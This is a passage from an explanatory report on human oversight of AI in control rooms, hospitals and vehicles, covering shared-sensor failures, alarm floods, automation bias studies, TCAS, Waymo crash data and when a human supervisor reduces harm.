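0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years of operation.

Engineers may multiply these probabilities only if the layers fail independently. The operator's figure has to be the chance of failing in this particular emergency, and the shutdown system's figure has to be the chance of failing when the operator has already failed. If one cause can disable both, engineers cannot tell from the separate averages how often they fail together. HSL's rules for LOPA therefore require layers to be independent, including those that rely on an operator's actions.

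### When the adviser uses the faulty sensor

Suppose the plant gives its operators an AI adviser, and the emergency begins with a temperature sensor that reads too low. The controller cuts the coolant in response, and the reactor heats up until a second sensor sets off the high-temperature alarm. The operator consults the adviser, which gets the reactor's temperature from the first sensor and reports that the reactor is cool and the alarm is probably false. An operator who accepts this does nothing. Without the adviser, he might have compared the two sensors and found the fault.

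If operators always follow the adviser, their probability of failing in this emergency approaches 1. The accident rate then rises tenfold, even though the alarm and shutdown system work as before.

| Situation | Operator fails | Shutdown fails | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers are independent | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Faulty sensor also misleads the operator's AI adviser | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
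| Shutdown system uses that sensor too | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The tenfold rise is a worst case, because it assumes that every emergency begins with the shared sensor and that the operator never questions the adviser. If only half begin there, and the operator responds as usual to the rest, the operator's failure probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The plant would then have 0.00055 accidents a year.

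An adviser may also help when its data are sound. If it then cuts the operator's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.02, the plant will be safer overall as long as the shared sensor starts fewer than about 8% of emergencies. Engineers could not tell from the adviser's average accuracy whether a plant is below that threshold. They would have to trace where the adviser's data come from.

They could also make the error worse by counting the adviser as an extra layer. If they gave the adviser a failure probability of 0.1, they would calculate 0.00001 accidents a year, but the real rate in the worst case was 100 times higher.

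In December 2005, long before control rooms had AI advisers, a shared instrument contributed to a disaster at the Buncefield depot in England. The gauge on a petrol tank stuck while a pipeline was filling the tank. The high-level alarms in the control room used the same gauge, so they did not sound. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow was also not working. The tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded and injured 43 people.

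HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* reports that the Buncefield investigation board recommended a highly reliable system to prevent tanks from overflowing. Chambers and Pearson (2011) recount in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* that a task group of regulators and companies then proposed using LOPA to work out how reliable that system had to be. Such a calculation would have been badly wrong at Buncefield if it had treated the gauge and the alarms as independent.

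### Milford Haven and the flood of alarms

Operators can also miss an emergency because they have too many alarms. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, causing 26 minor injuries. The Health and Safety Executive's investigation found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. ISA-18.2, an industry standard, defines an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes.

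Alarm floods happen because engineers set a limit for each reading separately, and one disturbance can push many readings past their limits at once. A failed pump, for instance, may cause low flow and low pressure downstream, a high level upstream, and temperature changes in several places. Each sets off its own alarm, although the operator has only one problem to solve.

The regulator, HSE, concluded in its summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, that the number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective. It also found other causes. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and the control-room displays gave no proper overview of the process. The refinery had modified equipment without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms therefore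 might not have prevented the explosion, but they would have given the operators more time to find the closed valve.

AI could help by grouping the alarms that come from one fault and listing the most urgent first. In a hypothetical plant, an operator faced with a flood of alarms has a 30% chance of spotting the critical one in time. Software that shortens the list to ten alarms includes the critical one 95% of the time, and the operator responds correctly to a listed alarm 90% of the time. The chance of a correct response rises to about 86%, even though the software leaves out the critical alarm 5% of the time.

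The benefit could disappear in an emergency unlike those in the software's training data. If the software kept the critical alarm on the list in only 20% of such emergencies, the operator would respond correctly in 18% of them, which is worse than with no filter. The operator could not tell the two kinds of emergency apart, because the list would be short in both. Engineers can exempt the most important alarms from filtering, but only those they recognised as important in advance.

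At Milford Haven, the effect of alarm-ranking software would also have depended heavily on the data it used. If it relied on the valve's indicated position, it could have ranked a high-level alarm as minor, on the assumption that liquid was draining from the vessel. Comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out could instead have led it to put the closed valve at the top of the list. Nobody can know which kind of software a refinery would have bought in 1994, but both would have seemed equally helpful on an ordinary day.

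### What AI does in control rooms now

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes both established and potential uses:

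- Small pre-trained models inside some modern controllers detect local anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state.
- Models that analyse data from a production line warn operators about early signs of equipment trouble.
- Models that analyse data from the whole site predict when equipment will need maintenance, or recommend actions to operators.
- Chatbots and other large language models mostly work on the business side, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

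The list suggests that plants mostly use predictive models rather than chatbots, and that much of this AI advises people instead of acting. It does not show how many plants use each kind of AI.

Companies have also used AI for supervised automation. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR had an AI controller run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. It adjusted valves that experienced staff had previously set by hand because conventional controllers could not manage the task. The successful trial showed that AI can control such a process, but it was too short to provide much evidence about rare failures. Even if dangerous faults occurred ten times a year on average, there would be about a 38% chance of seeing none in 35 days.

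CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It advises plants to limit such control unless a person is in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the process returns to conventional automation or manual operation. But a person who relies on the AI's own display to judge its actions is not an independent safeguard.

A model can also become less accurate when the plant changes. If a refinery switches to a different crude oil, readings that once signaled trouble may become normal, and new warning signs may appear that were not in the model's training data. CISA calls this loss of accuracy "model drift". Operators' past experience with the model is then a poor guide to when to trust it, as it is after a software update.

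Even software that only predicts when equipment will need maintenance can lead a plant to drop a safeguard. CISA gives a fictional example of a company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance, and names premature replacement of equipment as the risk. An undetected failure is more dangerous than an early replacement. If technicians stop inspecting generators that the software has not flagged, they may miss a failure that their old inspection schedule would have caught.

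### Asking a chatbot about the plant

Operators and managers usually read plant data from dashboards, which show many readings at once, but they could ask a chatbot instead. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared the two in a manufacturing scenario. They gave each of 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard and set them three increasingly complex tasks, each of which required finding and combining more pieces of information than the last.

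People who used the chatbot reported less mental effort overall and finished the less demanding tasks faster. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface made decisions consistently more accurate, and participants' self-rated data skills did not reliably change the results.

The experiment also measured intended reliance, or how willing participants were to base later decisions on the system. They did not prefer the chatbot as the only basis for those decisions. That is mildly reassuring, but the students in Skitka's flight simulation also doubted their aid and still made errors by following it.

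Figliè and colleagues studied manufacturing decision-makers working online with data that did not change, so the results may not carry over to a control room in an emergency. They measured how accurate the participants' decisions were, but not how often participants accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot. Other research they cite links overreliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations, and an operator in an emergency may well face both.

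A dashboard makes independent checks easier than a chatbot does, because it keeps a contradictory reading in view even if the operator did not ask for it. A chatbot's answer includes only what the software selected, and an operator who does not suspect that a second sensor shows something different will not ask about it. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the chatbot with a graphical overview and evidence that users can verify. An operator could then find information quickly through the chatbot while still seeing the rest of the plant.

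### Hazards that never reach the list

Engineers decide which safeguards a plant needs before it starts running, and some now use AI for that work too. A common method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the design section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to the flow, temperature and pressure. For "reverse flow" in a feed pipe, the team would ask what could push the reactor's contents back towards the storage tank, what would happen then, and what would prevent it. The engineers use the answers to choose which accident sequences to analyse with LOPA.

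If the team overlooks a hazard, nobody calculates its frequency or designs a safeguard for it. In the worked example, a reactor that overheats once every ten years has only 0.0001 accidents a year because an operator and a shutdown system are there to prevent them. If the team had overlooked overheating, and no other safeguard happened to stop it, the rate would be 0.1 accidents a year, which is 1,000 times as high.

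*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, summarises several studies of how well language models do parts of hazard analysis. Qi and colleagues tested four leading models on HAZOP and found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of the hazard analysis responses they examined. In a study of a different method, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated.

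These studies date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may do better. The percentages also cover only what the models wrote, which a reviewer can check line by line. They exclude the hazards that the models left out, which would go without safeguards.

### The "competence shadow" model

Siddique's own contribution is a mathematical model of what happens when AI drafts a hazard analysis and an engineer reviews it. The model assumes that the engineer keeps everything the AI got right, so the danger lies in the hazards the AI missed. Four mechanisms make the engineer less likely to find them:

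- The draft frames the problem, which makes hazards outside its categories harder to think of. Siddique assumes that the engineer can still reach 80% of the possibilities.
- Checking the draft takes time away from looking for anything else. The engineer keeps 30% of the effort for independent search.
- Engineers doubt a hazard that they found and the AI did not, so they retain only 70% of such findings.
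- Managers see the AI produce a draft in minutes and shorten the schedule, leaving the engineer with 60% of the original time.

The model multiplies these figures (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) to get about 0.10, meaning the engineer keeps about a tenth of the normal ability to find what the AI missed. Siddique assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and that the AI finds 65%. An engineer reviewing the AI's draft then finds about 8.6% of the remaining 35%, or 3% of all hazards. Together they find 68% of all hazards, fewer than the 85% the engineer would have found alone.

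Siddique calculates results for three other ways of working as well.

| Who does what | Calculated share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| AI drafts the analysis and one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Engineer does the analysis and AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and AI work separately, then combine their findings | 88% |
| Engineer does the analysis first, then AI looks for gaps | 90% |

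Siddique calculated all of these percentages from formulas and describes the inputs as illustrative values that nobody has measured in safety engineering. The experiments on anchoring and complacency described earlier give the mechanisms some support, but nobody knows how strongly the mechanisms affect engineers or whether their effects multiply as they do in the model.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed figures. If an engineer alone still finds 85% of hazards and the AI's draft finds 65%, the engineer will do better with the draft than alone only by keeping more than about 67% of the normal ability to find missed hazards. The mammogram readers in the eye-tracking study described earlier found 39% of unmarked cancers with AI prompts and 71% without, so they kept about 55% of their ability. If engineers behaved like those readers, the model would give about 81%, a loss of four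 percentage points instead of 17. The 55% is a measurement rather than a guess, although radiologists and engineers do very different work.

The comparison between ways of working is also not quite fair, partly because some of the advantage of separate work comes from extra people. Having three engineers review the AI's draft, rather than one, would raise the result from 68% to about 73%. The 90% for the engineer who goes first also depends on managers not shortening the schedule. If they cut that engineer's time by the same 40%, the figure falls to about 67%, and the advantage over reviewing a draft disappears. On these numbers, protecting the engineers' time matters at least as much as whether they work before or after the AI.

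The paper also contains an error that makes reviewing a draft look safer than it should. It gives 74% as the accuracy the AI needs for the review to be no worse than an engineer working alone. The paper's own formula gives about 84%, which is almost as accurate as the engineer.

Siddique's more general point holds despite these problems. Two hazard analyses can look identical even if engineers reasoned through one and only edited an AI draft of the other. Safety assessors who read only the finished document cannot tell how it was produced. Companies have a reason to edit AI drafts, because some vendors promise to cut certification work by 60% to 80%. Researchers could test the model directly in a controlled experiment by having engineers analyse the same plant with and without an AI draft and counting the known hazards they miss.

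### What CISA advises about dependence

CISA and its partners treat operators' dependence on AI as a safety risk in its own right. They warn that operators may miss critical information when the AI misses it, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. They also say AI may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions independently. They advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can invent plausible but false data.

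That advice leaves a gap, because a chatbot can determine a decision that an operator formally makes. A tired operator might, for example, ask whether an alarm is real and do whatever the chatbot recommends. To follow the advice, a plant would have to restrict which questions operators put to the chatbot, as well as which valves the chatbot can move.

Some of CISA's advice addresses the shared-sensor problem. The agency recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings, or their own senses. This works if the operator uses a source that the AI's fault cannot affect. Reading the same sensor on another screen would not be an independent check.

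CISA also recommends:

- adding the ways an AI system can fail, and how to bypass it, to the plant's existing safety procedures
- requiring vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice
- giving operators control over when to disable AI features
- learning how often the AI gives false alarms and misses real problems, and comparing the false alarms with how often real problems occur

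This guidance is voluntary, whereas the EU Machinery Regulation will bind manufacturers from January 2027. CISA encourages operators to ask for explanations of AI decisions, but leaves open whether current tools for explaining them are good enough for industrial use.

The guidance presents operators' dependence on AI as a risk but does not use investigated accidents to show how often it causes harm. The rest of the evidence here also includes no documented plant accidents caused by reliance on AI. Milford Haven and Buncefield involved conventional equipment, the worked example is a calculation, and the experiments took place away from running plants. The evidence is much weaker than it is for cars, where investigators have reconstructed fatal crashes second by second.

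The lack of documented accidents is not strong evidence of safety, because such accidents would be rare even if the problem were serious. A company with 100 reactors like the one in the worked example would expect one accident in 100 years if the layers were independent, and one in ten years if its AI adviser misled operators in every emergency. Even in the second case, it would have about a 60% chance of going five years without an accident.

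The company could find the problem sooner by counting how often the automatic shutdown triggers. The 100 reactors would need about one automatic shutdown a year if operators judged independently of the adviser, and about ten if it misled them. After each shutdown, engineers could compare the adviser's output with the sensor readings and ask the operator why nobody had stopped the reactor by hand.

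## Ways of working that reduce overreliance

An operator paying full attention can still follow advice from an AI system that relies on a faulty sensor, so telling staff to be careful is a weak remedy. Employers and designers can instead change when people see the advice, what they see with it, who else checks it, where the system may run and how much work each person has. Most of these changes take time or cause people to reject some correct advice.

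### Answering before seeing the advice

The clinician examines the case and records her judgement, then sees the software's suggestion and keeps or changes her answer. Answering first is meant to stop an early suggestion, such as a green overlay, from anchoring her judgement.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related designs on 199 laypeople recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

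When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its advice followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the other three designs. They chose the right ingredient in only 8% of these cases, compared with 27% for the other designs and 49% for people with no AI. The three designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Overreliance for the whole decision, including the replacement, fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. There was also no significant difference between the three designs, so answering first may work no better than a short wait.

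People who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. So a hospital shouldn't choose a design just by asking staff which they prefer.

Professionals gained less. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings along with the image, and eight had to answer before seeing them. The table covers the findings that experts were least likely to disagree about.

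| | Saw the AI's findings immediately | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy when the AI was right** | 96% | 94% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was wrong** | 62% | 66% |

With so few participants, both differences could be due to chance. Taken at face value, they mean that answering first improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was right 94% of the time across all findings. With an AI that accurate, answering first would be worthwhile only if each error prevented by answering first would have done at least about eight times as much harm as each error added.

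The radiologists who answered first revised only 5% of their answers that conflicted with the AI's. Answering first took about the same time, though, averaging 189 seconds per image compared with 191. It made little difference to life-threatening findings, perhaps because radiologists already examined those more carefully.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a chatbot either before or after answering written cases. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the chatbot. Those who consulted it first scored 85%, and the difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the chatbot's answer first did about 9% better. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial mostly measured the benefit of good advice and gives little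 evidence about protection from bad advice.

The transcripts also suggested that the physician's answer, which the chatbot received along with the case, influenced its supposedly independent analysis. To get a separate opinion, a hospital should give the chatbot only the case.

Answering first makes most sense when the advice is often wrong or when following a wrong suggestion would be disastrous. But *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research in which techniques of this kind made automation bias worse. Answering first also can't help a driver using partial driving automation, because the car acts without waiting for her answer.

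### Showing uncertainty

An overlay may look the same whether the software's confidence in a suggestion is very high or very low. Developers can show this difference by attaching a probability to each suggestion, which is meant to help people spend their limited checking time on the suggestions most likely to be wrong. They test the probabilities on cases with known answers, where about 80% of the suggestions marked "80%" should be correct.

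*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that displaying the AI's confidence had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

The dog X-ray experiment suggests one reason. The AI showed radiologists a probability for every finding, and a red triangle when that probability reached 60%. Among those who saw the AI's findings immediately, 20% reported findings with a probability of 55% to 59%, and 48% reported those between 60% and 65%. The probabilities in the two ranges were close, but the triangle turned them into a yes or no. Designers who want people to use the probability shouldn't place a much more prominent signal beside it.

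Uncertainty displays also do little to help staff catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 suggestions and marks 100 suggestions as doubtful, including 30 of the wrong ones. Staff who check those 100 thoroughly and catch 80% of the errors among them will find 24. If they skip the other 900 because the system gave them a high probability, they will miss all 20 errors there.

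### Explanations and outlines

Designers add explanations to AI advice so that people can spot faulty reasoning and reject the advice, but a plausible explanation gives people another reason to agree. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation tested changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect. The paper also describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which explanations increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians were more resistant.

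People may not look at an AI's explanation when they need it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tracked physicians' eyes as they chose drug doses for simulated patients. The physicians looked more at the AI screen when its recommendation was unsafe, but not more at the explanations on it. They also did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor.

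Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled newer experiments on generative AI and found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. This does not show that explanations help people catch errors. If an explanation makes people accept advice more often, and the advice is usually right, their average performance will improve even if they follow more of the wrong advice.

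An outline around a suspicious area is easier to check than an argument. Watts, a medical imaging manager, describes a 2023 pilot study by Bernstein and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays performed better when the AI outlined the area it had identified. This was true even when the AI was wrong, possibly because the radiologists knew exactly where to look.

The study also found that wrong results swayed radiologists less if the software would delete rejected results instead of keeping them on file. A radiologist may agree with a doubtful result because she fears having to explain later why she ignored it. But deleting the result destroys evidence that investigators may need after an accident. A hospital could keep rejected results in a separate log, although radiologists might worry about that too.

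### A second reader

A second reader can catch what the first misses, including findings that the AI did not mark. If each reader misses 40% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 16%. But if the same AI output misleads both, the second reader may catch nothing extra. The second reader should therefore examine the case without seeing the AI's output or the first reader's conclusion. This roughly doubles the reading time, and someone has to settle disagreements.

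Hospitals can limit the extra work of second opinions by asking for them only when the first clinician is unsure. In the intensive care simulation, physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rose to 92% when Festor and colleagues also counted cases in which the physician asked for senior help. The higher figure overstates the protection if the senior colleague would sometimes have accepted the unsafe dose. Asking only when unsure also doesn't help when a clinician is confidently wrong.

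A colleague who argues for the AI can also weaken a correct judgement. In the same study, an experimenter playing a nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change each physician's mind about an unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, accepted the recommendation after first rejecting it.

### Limits on where and how much people use a system

A driver who turns on automation in a place or conditions it cannot handle may not find out until an emergency. Designers can prevent this by having the car check its location and the conditions first, and keep the automation off if either is unsuitable. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing its path in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

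The drawback is that drivers cannot use the system on some trips and must take over at the boundary, so the car should give notice well before reaching it. Location is fairly easy to check, but a limit on poor visibility works only if the car can detect when its cameras' view is degraded. Limits are also weaker if drivers can dismiss them. Kahn and colleagues observe that, after Tesla's 2023 recall, drivers could choose to ignore safety features in the software update.

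Employers can also limit how much work each person has to check, because complacency grows when other tasks compete for attention. Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes and a proper check takes three minutes. She can check 120 suggestions, so if her manager gives her 200, she must either approve 80 without checking them or check all 200 badly.

The evidence for workload limits is mostly indirect. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach, Aubreville and colleagues, wrong AI advice did more damage when the experts were in a hurry, but time pressure lowered their overall accuracy less when they had the AI. A manager who looked only at the overall results might conclude that the AI made it safe to give staff less time. Keeping time for checking means giving up some of the savings that led the employer to buy the system.

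### Testing people with planted errors

Employers can test whether any of these measures works by planting errors and counting how many of them workers catch. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software tells screeners whether they caught or missed the planted image, and the airport can calculate each screener's catch rate.

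A hospital could similarly plant wrong suggestions among the AI's genuine ones. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 69% by Wilson's method.

| Planted errors | Caught | Range with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

With 100 planted errors, the hospital could expect about 16 to 25 of every 50 real errors to get through, if real errors were as easy to catch as planted ones. The range should be wider if a few reviewers provided all the answers, because one careless reviewer could affect many answers.

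Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones because they are rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Employers can test for this by planting errors at several frequencies and seeing whether the catch rate falls as errors become rarer. Frequent planted errors may also keep people alert, so people may catch fewer errors after the planting stops.

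How well staff catch planted errors also depends on which errors the testers choose. An obvious overdose is easier to reject than a slightly wrong dose that looks normal. Testers can plant only errors they have thought of, and staff may learn to recognise them.

Inserting a fake weapon into an X-ray image is harmless because the software reveals that it is fake before anybody acts on it. Similar tests for surgeons and chemical plant operators should be run in simulators, because a wrong overlay during a real operation could lead to a cut within seconds, and a false reading in a working plant could hide a real emergency.

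Festor and colleagues tested 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they set doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, doing far better than the surgeons who accepted 60.6% of wrong overlays.

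The errors were easier to catch because the unsafe doses were extreme, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and nobody was in a hurry. The physicians also knew that nobody had tested the AI on current patients. All of them chose their own doses first, which may have helped, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If only 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved the same way would stop about eight of those and 287 safe ones. Stopping the safe ones might do little harm if the physicians' own doses were also reasonable, but it would remove much of the system's benefit. Tests should therefore measure how often people wrongly reject advice as well as how often they catch errors.

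### When a person makes the result worse

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues compared human-AI teams with people alone and AI alone. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different kinds of test could be compared. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone.

The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments shows the contrast:

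| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel task, people did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

Their 2026 update covered 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. People working with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples, so errors may remain. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the better results.

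These averages are a reason to question human review, but they don't show that removing it is safe. Many of the participants were online workers or students, and an average can hide rare, fatal errors. The comparison also sets a high standard because it uses the better performer in each experiment, and an employer may not know in advance which performer that will be.

### Überlingen: two instructions and 36 seconds

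On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning that would normally have alerted him. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

Seven seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the automatic instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

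Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, found that the controller noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS instruction. It also found the rules on using TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now tell pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise.

The Tupolev's crew relied too little on TCAS, which was right, when they followed the controller instead. TCAS was also better placed to direct the crews, because the two aircraft's systems communicated directly and selected opposite manoeuvres, while the controller could not see their instructions to the pilots. Opposite manoeuvres protect people only if both crews follow them, so letting each crew judge for itself would defeat the system. The pilots still fly the aircraft, but TCAS determines whether they climb or descend.

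### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The US Air Force gave the F-16's automation more control. Fighter pilots can fly into the ground because they lose their bearings, concentrate on a target or black out in a hard turn, and a pilot who has blacked out can't respond to an alarm.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered F-16 service in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not acted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, it recovered a student's aircraft after he blacked out, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to pull up.

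Engineers designed the system to wait until a capable pilot would already have acted, so it rarely overrides a correct decision. They did this because pilots would reject a system that interfered with deliberate low flying. Pilots can override the system, and they do the rest of the flying. Its success supports letting a machine take over from the pilot for one well-defined emergency manoeuvre, which is much easier to test than a whole flight.

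### What driverless taxis show

Driverless taxis are the best test so far of removing the person. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs Level 4 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas and on similar roads. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They also had 96% fewer crashes in which vehicles collided at an intersection and someone was injured (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

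This comparison is much fairer than the one Tesla made for its supervised system, because it accounts for mileage, location and type of road. But the researchers worked for Waymo, and the crash figures for human drivers depend partly on an estimate of how many crashes go unreported. The cars drove mainly on city streets in four warm US cities, so the results do not cover snow or fast rural roads.

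The study also covers too few miles to show whether the taxis cause fewer deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so we would expect them to have fewer than one in the study's 56.7 million. A fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

The researchers compared driverless cars with ordinary drivers, some of whom were drunk, tired or on the phone, but not with the same cars under an attentive supervisor. The results are good evidence that a driverless service can be safer than ordinary driving on these streets, but they don't show that removing a supervisor made the cars safer.

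Two incidents in San Francisco show how a driver might have helped. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A driver who had seen her go under the car would probably have stayed still. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across the city, and some Waymo taxis stopped in the road. Waymo said the cars had sent so many requests for confirmation to remote staff that the replies were delayed. The driverless cars still relied on people, and one unusual event affected many of them at once.

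### When to keep a supervisor

Supporters of full automation argue that a person who cannot intervene in time gives false assurance. A company may release a system that isn't safe on its own because a supervisor is supposed to catch its errors, and then blame the supervisor. A reviewer may also overrule a system that is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* sets out the argument that if AI consistently outperforms physicians at a diagnostic task, a physician's review may only add errors.

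Supporters of human supervision reply that removing the person also removes a defence against failures nobody foresaw. Past performance is a poor guide to situations that are new to the system, but a person may understand them from ordinary experience. One software fault can also affect thousands of machines, while human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at once.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *e* be the share of the system's actions that are dangerously wrong, *c* the share of those that the supervisor corrects in time, and *o* the share of correct actions that the supervisor overrides with a harmful result. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, supervision reduces harm when:

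*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*

Suppose the system is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 actions and the supervisor corrects 60% of those errors. She prevents 0.6 accidents per 1,000 actions. If she harmfully overrides one in 1,000 correct actions, she causes about one accident and makes the system less safe. If she does so only once in 10,000, she causes about 0.1 and makes the system safer. But if engineers then make the system ten times safer, she would prevent only 0.06 accidents while still causing about 0.1, doing slightly more harm than good. A supervisor who was useful at first may therefore make the system less safe as it improves, unless she also makes fewer mistakes.

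The share of errors she corrects depends on three conditions:

- **Time:** She must be able to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. A physician reviewing a dose can usually do this, but a blacked-out pilot cannot.
- **Independent information:** She needs evidence that the system's fault has not affected, such as a separate sensor or a direct view.
- **Measured ability:** She must have caught enough errors in realistic tests, including rare ones, without rejecting too much correct advice.

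If any of these is missing, a company can't justify relying on the supervisor. But the machine isn't necessarily safe without her, so a company that wants to remove her needs evidence of how it performs alone in the conditions where it will operate. Without that evidence, the company should limit the system to easier conditions, redesign it to allow more time, or not use it.

How well people guard against unforeseen failures is harder to measure, because testers cannot plant errors they have not imagined. But people can guard against such failures without watching every action. Someone who could never correct a driverless taxi's steering within a second may still notice that dozens of taxis have stopped at traffic lights that have lost power, and withdraw the fleet within minutes. People can therefore supervise a fleet whose driving is fully automated, provided they have their own source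 of information, enough staff for a bad day and the authority to stop the service.

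## What regulators require of human oversight

Regulators mostly require that an AI system be designed so a person can oversee it, and that someone be assigned to do so. They usually don't require companies to prove, before selling the system, that its supervisors will have the time, information and ability to catch its errors. The most detailed oversight rules are in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, but its two main articles on human oversight don't apply yet.

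### What the provider must build

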